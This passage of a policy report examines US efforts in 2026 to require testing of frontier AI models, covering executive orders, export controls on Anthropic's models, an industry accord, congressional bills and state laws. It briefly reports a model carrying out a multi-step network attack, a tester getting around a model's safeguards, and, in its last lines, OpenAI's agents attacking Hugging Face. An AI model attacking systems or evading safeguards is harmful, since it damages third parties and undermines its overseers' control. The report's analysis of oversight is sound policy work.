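A president might get a company to comply by threatening to use the Act, without going to court. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this threat against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein thought the threat only had to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour, but Anthropic kept its restrictions. A testing scheme based on the Act would also depend on Congress renewing the law, since the extension in force at the time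 ran only through September 2026.

### Government contracts and consumer protection

The government can choose what it buys, so it could refuse any model without a recognised evaluation, as OpenAI's blueprint proposes. A secretary could add or drop such a requirement as quickly as other contract terms. In January Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to add wording that allows "any lawful use" to all its AI contracts. But a developer that earns its money from the public can give up government business and avoid the evaluation.

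The government has less freedom to punish a developer for refusing its terms. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but the litigation was ongoing in June.

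The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer falsely claims that outside experts tested its model, the commission can treat the claim as deception, but it has much weaker grounds to act against a developer that makes no claims. The FTC can also require regular checks as part of a settlement. Facebook's 2012 privacy settlement required outside audits every two years for 20 years. Such terms can stay in force through several presidencies, though a later commission may reopen them. In December 2025, for example, the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in response to Trump's AI policy.

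### Agreements that outlived Biden's order

The Biden administration also started voluntary testing through its AI Safety Institute, which made the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and kept it testing models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI also predate the June order, according to CPO Magazine. Because the programme is voluntary, CAISI cannot require companies to provide their models. The programme probably outlasted the reporting duty for the same reason, since a new administration could keep it without imposing obligations on companies.

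### From Mythos to the order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently, and Ball and Frazier cite its finding that the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. A person would need about 20 hours to do the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

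Test results and a company's own warning were enough to make the administration reconsider its hands-off policy, even though no disaster had happened. Evaluations can therefore create pressure for more evaluations.

Tom's Hardware reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made review before release mandatory. Some compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. By May, the text made review voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Developers could give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners.

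Trump planned to sign that version on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Sacks dropped his opposition once officials had cut the 90 days to 30, and Trump signed the order on June 2 without a ceremony. A few people with access to the president had delayed and weakened a voluntary scheme.

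The order directs the National Security Agency to consult other officials and decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber skills. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might therefore not qualify. A developer that opts in also works with the agencies to choose the partners that get the model next. The developer can apparently still release the model if the 30 days run out or the agencies disagree with it about a flaw.

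Even this order drew an objection from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He called it a step in the right direction but worried that the NSA director's discretion could be used against companies in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic.

### The export controls of June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the more restricted model, and Fable 5 was its public version with extra safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

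The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and within reach of other public models. The company had voluntarily spent the weeks before launch testing the safeguards with the US government, the British institute and private testers, but the government still acted against the model a few days after release.

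The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send prompts and get answers without receiving the model's weights or code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. A lawsuit challenged the order on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule on the order.

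The export controls gave the Commerce Department something close to approval power while they lasted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and to work with the government on protocols for releasing future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI, which had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with the government, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on the government's request alone.

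In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck calls voluntary review the "legal ceiling" on what the executive can do without Congress. The June episode suggests that officials can require more than that in practice, at least until a company challenges them in court. But they acted without a published test, deadline or hearing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) warns that without broader safety rules, the department may have no better tool than one-off private directives.

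### An unpublished framework and a one-page accord

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders have little way of knowing which models have gone through it or whether any developer has declined.

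On September 29 Trump signed a one-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised to put internal controls on their models, appoint a team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that some of the companies were already doing part of this or had promised to. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

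Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but a release doesn't depend on the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or single testing method.

It still marked a change in the administration's view of outside testers. Sacks had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience". According to Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, officials also distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down.

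On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers to study cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

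On December 3, before any audits under the accord had begun, the task force met the companies that had signed it. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Consumer-protection law might make some of these promises enforceable. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and then skips it may be deceiving its customers, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the task force. But the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, and it would be hard to prove that a company that missed that date hadn't tried to meet it.

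### Does voluntary testing lead to a mandate?

Voluntary testing can supply much of what a mandate needs. CAISI's staff get practice, developers get used to handing over models before release, and Congress could use the NSA's benchmark to decide which models a law should cover. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, finds that the June order builds significant institutions although it is voluntary in form. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

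The accord may also reduce resistance to a law, because the FRONTIER Act includes many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

Voluntary promises have led to a binding rule before. Biden obtained safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, and his executive order followed in October. But that rule was another executive action, and the next president revoked it. More than three years after the first commitments, Congress had still not passed a law requiring testing.

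Some people support voluntary testing because they expect it to prevent a mandate. Ball and Frazier urged the labs to accept it partly because it was the option "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table". Eastland describes the September accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules. The accord came five weeks before the midterms, when more than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. Speaker Johnson, who thinks AI companies can police themselves, attended the White House meeting. Members who agree with him can now cite the signed accord as action on AI.

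Some of what the voluntary schemes build would also be hard to reuse. A private verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act could not run a classified benchmark without security clearance, and if six companies each use a different auditor, they may end up with six different methods. An order to set up tests also does not provide the staff to run them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the June process, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

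Voluntary testing so far seems to have made a mandate easier to run but less urgent to pass. The June export controls probably made a mandate seem more urgent to the companies, because they showed how unpredictable oversight can be without a statute. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI warned that the kind of oversight it had accepted for GPT-5.6 "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

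The episode did not change Anthropic's position, since Amodei had called for a power to block models days before the letter arrived. But any developer deciding how hard to lobby for a statute now knows that the government can take its best product off the market on a Friday evening. If a company misses the accord's December 31 deadline for having an auditor and suffers no consequence, the sponsors of a mandatory bill can cite that as evidence that voluntary promises are unreliable.

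## The route through Congress

A testing requirement that binds every frontier developer and survives a change of president needs a statute. The House and Senate must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto. In early December 2026, the main testing bills were still in committee. They will lapse when the new Congress takes office on January 3, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

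### Who can stop a bill

House officials refer a new bill to every committee whose subjects it touches, while the Senate usually picks one, so a bill's wording affects where it goes. The bill from Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and it went to the House Oversight Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Gottheimer's bill was referred in part to the House Intelligence Committee because it makes the NSA the reviewer. Sponsors can try to word a bill so that it goes to a committee with a sympathetic chair, but a bill that goes to two committees may stall in either.

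A committee then has to hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair decides whether to hold one, and most bills never get that far. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, cancelled a markup before the August recess, so no senator had to vote against anything. According to Stan, Cruz said he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

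In the House, the Speaker largely decides which bills reach the floor, where a simple majority can pass them. If he blocks a bill, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but members of the Speaker's own party seldom sign one. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The House recessed anyway, cancelling nearly two weeks of votes.

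The Senate is a bigger obstacle because opponents can prolong debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. A 2026 data centre bill asked utility regulators to consider making large power customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. It passed the House by 417 to 3 but failed in the Senate on September 30 with 57 votes in favour and 43 against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that all but four Democrats voted no. They objected that the bill's measures were optional, and they had little wish to help its Republican sponsor win re-election. A testing bill could fail in the same way if senators who support testing think it is too weak.

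Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If Congress has adjourned for good by then, he can kill the bill by leaving it unsigned, and Congress cannot override him. A testing bill that passed in the last days of December would run this risk.

| Stage | Who can stop the bill | Who holds that power from January |
|---|---|---|
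| Committee | The chair, or a majority of the committee | Democratic chairs, probably including Maria Cantwell at Senate Commerce |
| House floor | The Speaker, or a majority of members | Hakeem Jeffries and the Democratic majority |
| Senate floor | The majority leader, or 41 senators | Chuck Schumer, or the 44 Republicans if nearly all of them hold together |
| President | The president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override him | Donald Trump |

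### Ways round the usual stages

The Senate can skip both debate and the 60-vote test by unanimous consent, but a single objection stops the bill. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried this on September 29 with his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had introduced the bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, and no Republicans (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). He can hardly have expected it to pass, but his request put a Republican objection on record five weeks before the election.

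The next day Cruz blocked a bill from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). In January he will lose control of the committee's agenda, but he and every other senator can still object.

Sponsors can also attach a proposal to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, such as the yearly defence authorisation, which sets military policy. In early December members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to this year's version, and Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Jeffries both supported this. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything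 in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

West is probably too confident. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left the legal protections of internet platforms in place, but Congress overrode him within ten days. A technology bill on its own would have struggled to win two-thirds of both chambers, so attaching a testing requirement to the defence bill is attractive. However, a few party and committee leaders settle the final text, and any of them can insist on dropping an addition without a public vote. The chip proposals had the impetus of a scandal at Nvidia and the support of both House leaders, while the testing bills had no such agreement between leaders.

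Democrats could also use reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (Smith and Worcester, 2026) reports that Schumer says Democrats want to work with Republicans but will otherwise act alone, partly through reconciliation. But senators can strike out any provision whose effect on the budget is incidental to its purpose. That rule would probably exclude a requirement to test models, though it might allow funding for CAISI's testers. Trump could still veto a reconciliation bill.

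### The House bills of 2026

The year's main House effort began as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4 with two more members from each party. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.

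The draft's most disputed clause would have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Brad Carson, a founder of the super PAC network Public First, who also runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override a "generational mistake". ARI had already begun an advertising campaign aimed at Trahan in her own state, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also reports Carson's remark. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

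The timing also made passage less likely. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the legislation, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Cantwell answered "It's June" when a reporter asked her whether Congress could pass anything in 2026.

The narrower FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced in July, still restricted what states could require. In November, with Democrats set to take the majority, Trahan began rewriting it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement and set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

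Trahan will not need Obernolte's vote to get a bill through the next House. But a bill without a Republican author is politically riskier for Republican senators to support, and Obernolte is well regarded in his party on AI. If he leaves, Trahan also loses someone who could argue for the bill at the White House.

Gottheimer and Lawler announced their American AI Security Act on September 18 but did not introduce it until November 10, according to MeriTalk. The bill would lapse less than eight weeks later, so they were presumably preparing for the next Congress. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members and chairs from both parties, could supply cosponsors for either bill.

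### Why the Senate talks stalled

The Senate negotiations in September looked promising because of who was taking part. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, could bring a bill to the floor, Cruz could hold a markup, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota could win Democratic support. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week.

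The duty of care under discussion would have required the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If the government blocked a release, the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

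By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz, who said he was frustrated, told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

Disagreements over who should test models and what to do about state laws were already public. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges". Cruz also wanted federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws, and the draft would have overridden them. A compromise on testing seems possible, since several bills already combine public and private testers. The dispute over state laws is harder to resolve because each side makes its position a condition for voting yes.

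Trump publicly dismissed the warnings about AI in mid-September, which made agreement less likely. Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) describes him as leading the opposition to regulation and Johnson as largely deferring to the White House. Republican senators who signed a deal would have taken a political risk for a bill the House might never consider. On the day the talks were reported to be at a standstill, Johnson attended Trump's meeting with technology executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

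Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. Her own framework of October 7 had six points and no legislative text. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would set standards, and both government and private testers would examine models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while a private tester might be suited to studying whether agents deceive their operators. Dividing the work this way could settle much of the argument between Klobuchar and Cruz.

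The framework left the penalties undecided and covered children's use of AI and worker training as well as frontier models. The additional topics could bring in Democrats who care little about catastrophic risk, but would also give opponents more to object to. The aide said the framework might become more than one bill. Cantwell's position has changed a lot since earlier in the year, when she cosponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, with voluntary testing standards.

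The lame-duck session had produced no sign of an agreement by early December. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Cantwell will probably be scheduling markups by then.

### The contest over a select committee

Some Democrats want to take AI away from the existing committees. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado senator who lists strong third-party evaluation among his priorities, proposed a select committee on AI. He withheld his endorsement in the Senate leadership race while he pressed both candidates for a plan. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted to see details first, and Sanders, who expects to lead the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the idea. Cruz said that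 moving the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

Van Hollen lost to Schumer by 38 votes to 12 on December 1. Schumer has not taken a position on the panel, but his spokeswoman told the Associated Press that he was working with the incoming committee heads on an AI agenda, which suggests he will leave the bills with them. In the House, Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel as recently as October, despite resistance from committee leaders who would lose influence.

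A select committee helps a testing bill only if it has the power to write legislation, which many select committees lack. In 2002 the House had one combine a dozen committees' recommendations into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. An AI panel with that power could settle which committee has the final say over testing by the NSA, Commerce or the Energy Department. A panel that could only hold hearings might still educate members, but its report would go to the existing committees, whose chairs could cite its work as a reason to wait.

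### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats won 259 House seats and Republicans 173, with three seats not yet included in the count. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, including two independents who sit with them, to the Republicans' 44, according to Xinhua's *Chuck Schumer re-elected as Senate Democratic leader in closed-door meeting* (2026). The table shows how many Republican votes a testing bill would need if every member voted and every Democrat and both independents supported it.

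| Vote | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. Absences would also slightly lower the number of votes needed, because an override takes two-thirds of those voting.

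Assuming full party unity is optimistic. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes lawmakers as "all over the map" on AI even within their own parties. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause on advanced AI development, so she may find mandatory testing too weak. Several new Democratic senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas, according to WPXI's *Schumer defeats Van Hollen to remain Senate Democratic leader*. They could find it too strict. The sponsors would need another Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no. With five defections, they would need nine Republican senators to end debate and 16 to override a veto.

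At least four Republican senators have shown an interest. Hawley cosponsored the 2025 testing bill, Young wrote the one on voluntary standards, and Thune and Cruz negotiated with Klobuchar. But they want different things, so a bill that attracts one of them may put off another. Hawley says he rejects any law that the companies help to write, and he now emphasises making them liable for reckless design, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Cruz wants to limit state laws.

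An override is much less likely. Six House Republicans (Obernolte, Lawler, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Nathaniel Moran and Celeste Maloy) have put their names to AI safety proposals. Even if all six were in the next House and agreed to defy Trump, the sponsors would need 25 more House Republicans. In all, about 18 per cent of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators would have to vote against Trump on an issue he has made a matter of loyalty.

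Trump's position therefore matters more than the 60-vote rule. If he supported a testing bill, it would probably be easy to find four Republican senators to vote for it. If he opposed it, a simple majority in the Senate would not be enough to override his veto. Van Hollen had called for changes to the filibuster, the practice of blocking bills by unlimited debate, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026). His defeat makes such changes less likely, but they would not have removed the president's veto.

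Trump does sign bills that Democrats help to write. On December 3 he signed the bipartisan bill on energy permits (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*) and praised its Democratic sponsors by name. But that bill combined the faster construction he wanted with consumer protections that Democrats wanted. An AI testing bill has to offer him something comparable to faster construction.

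### The preemption bargain

Supporters of mandatory testing could make Republicans and the industry an obvious offer, which is federal preemption of state AI laws. Trump has sought to stop states from regulating AI since at least December 2025, and the White House argued in March that a patchwork of conflicting laws would undermine American innovation, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026). In the simplest version of the bargain, Republicans and the industry would accept a federal testing mandate in exchange for one set of rules in place of many.

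Companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws because each new one can bring another definition, deadline and regulator. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also argues that inconsistent requirements fall hardest on small businesses. That is a weak argument for overriding frontier testing laws, since those laws mostly don't apply to small businesses. The largest developers have a better case, since they would rather prepare for one evaluation than for several that cover similar questions in different ways.

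Many Democrats refuse to preempt state AI laws because states have acted while Congress has not. If a federal law overrode state rules and then proved weak, or a later administration neglected it, nobody could quickly fill the gap. Schatz, who will count Democratic votes as Senate whip, led a bill in March to repeal Trump's order against state AI laws. In September, ARI and other groups told Senate leaders in a letter that their minimum terms included a federal floor and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all signed it, so the resistance does not come only from the left.

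Some state Republicans object too. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, told the same December panel as Schruers that the FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws would last too long, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A clause that overrides only state rules on catastrophic risk might therefore meet less resistance than one that also covers child safety or fraud.

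In its clearest vote on the subject, on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium, which Cruz reworked in the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money. Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with him, then withdrew her support and moved to strike the moratorium altogether. The moratorium failed even though it needed only a simple majority, because it was part of a reconciliation bill. Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the defence bill later that year.

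Opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99 votes suggest. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose, and several other Republicans who voted with him had supported some version of it. The moratorium also offered the states nothing in return, whereas a testing bill would replace their rules with federal ones. The vote is strong evidence that preemption would fail on its own, but much weaker evidence that a bill combining it with a testing mandate would fail.

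Trahan's rewrite turns the federal standard from a ceiling on state rules into a floor. That should please the Democrats and safety groups who attacked her June draft, and the bill could pass the House with Democratic votes alone. But industry would have much less reason to lobby for it, and Republicans who wanted uniform rules would be voting for a new federal requirement on top of the state ones.

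To pass the Senate, a bill has to gain at least four more Republicans than it loses Democrats. Suppose a ceiling gains 15 Republicans but loses 12 Democrats, while a floor gains three Republicans and loses no Democrats. Both versions get 59 votes and fail. A narrower ceiling that gained ten Republicans and lost five Democrats would get 61. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why negotiators are likely to spend so much time on the exact scope of the override.

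Congress could limit a federal override of state AI laws in several ways. Anthropic's draft would override only state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. Congress could also make the override expire, or delay it until federal evaluators are at work. OpenAI has urged Congress to build on existing state measures, which would make an override easier for supporters of those measures to accept.

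Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who also spoke on the panel, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the ordinary rules of preemption. Courts would then set aside a state law only if a developer could not obey both the state and federal laws, or if the state law obstructed the federal one. Most Democrats could probably accept this approach. Trump would gain little from it, so the sponsors might have to offer him something outside AI policy to get his signature.

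## State laws and the contest over federal preemption

While Congress exchanged drafts, three states enacted safety laws for frontier developers: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. All three require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year. None of the three requires developers to give a model to an independent tester before release, so even the most active states require less than Gottheimer and OpenAI propose for the federal government.

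### Why states can act when Congress does not

Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws. A bill in such a state still has to get through committees, but few state legislatures have anything like the US Senate's 60-vote rule, and the president cannot veto a state law.

A state's governor is its most important veto point because there are fewer others. Some governors also have national ambitions. Curi (2026), in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, reports that Gavin Newsom of California and JB Pritzker of Illinois, both possible presidential candidates in 2028, have taken up AI safety while Washington is stalled.

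A state law on frontier models can have effects far outside the state. A developer sells much the same model everywhere under one company-wide safety plan, so if an Illinois auditor finds a fault in the plan, people in Ohio benefit too. The developer could escape the law only by leaving the state's market. Leaving a small state might cost little, but leaving California, where many of the companies also have their offices, would cost a great deal. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* objects to this reach because a law passed in Denver or Sacramento could in effect become federal regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests something like this has already happened, describing the three state laws as essentially a national framework.

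### SB 1047 and the lighter laws that followed

| Bill | Main requirements | Independent audit or evaluation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Safety duties for developers and computing providers; ability to shut a model down | Required | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Legislators added it, then removed it | Law since September 2025 |
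| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Published safety protocol, incident reports | In the original bill, but not in the signed text | Law since December 2025 |
| HB 286 (Utah, 2026) | Published safety and child-protection plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None | Stalled in the House |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Every year from 2028 | Law since July 2026 |
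| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Standards and a public registry for AI auditors | Voluntary | Law since September 2026 |

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing, along with expensive modified versions of them. It put duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the bill's shutdown requirement was among its most controversial terms. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome.

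OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic moved to cautious support after amendments in August 2024 that, among other changes, dropped a proposed state division for frontier models. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

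That argument calls for a broader law, but the one Newsom signed a year later was narrower. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version would also have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed that provision, which would have partly met Newsom's objection. His stated reason for the veto was therefore a poor guide to what he would sign. The burden of the duties and the industry's resistance to them seem to have mattered more.

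After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts. They published it in June 2025 and recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and the use of third-party evaluations. In July, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed that requirement before the final vote. Instead, developers have to disclose whether they used one. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025), so the legislature can regularly reconsider the requirement it removed.

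New York's RAISE Act lost its outside evaluations later in the process. Both chambers passed the bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes. A New York governor can make a signature conditional on amendments that the legislature passes afterwards, which gives companies a second chance to lobby after losing the vote. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, during which the audit requirement was quietly dropped. The bill also lost its whistleblower protections and a special category for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. The final law was close to California's.

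### How Illinois kept its audits

Illinois began with nearly the same text and added yearly audits. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The trade associations also fought the audits in Illinois. A TechNet representative told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Springfield Business Journal, which made it hard for legislators to believe that audits were unworkable. OpenAI's support was a large shift from its opposition to SB 1047. The shift came before OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack can't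 explain it.

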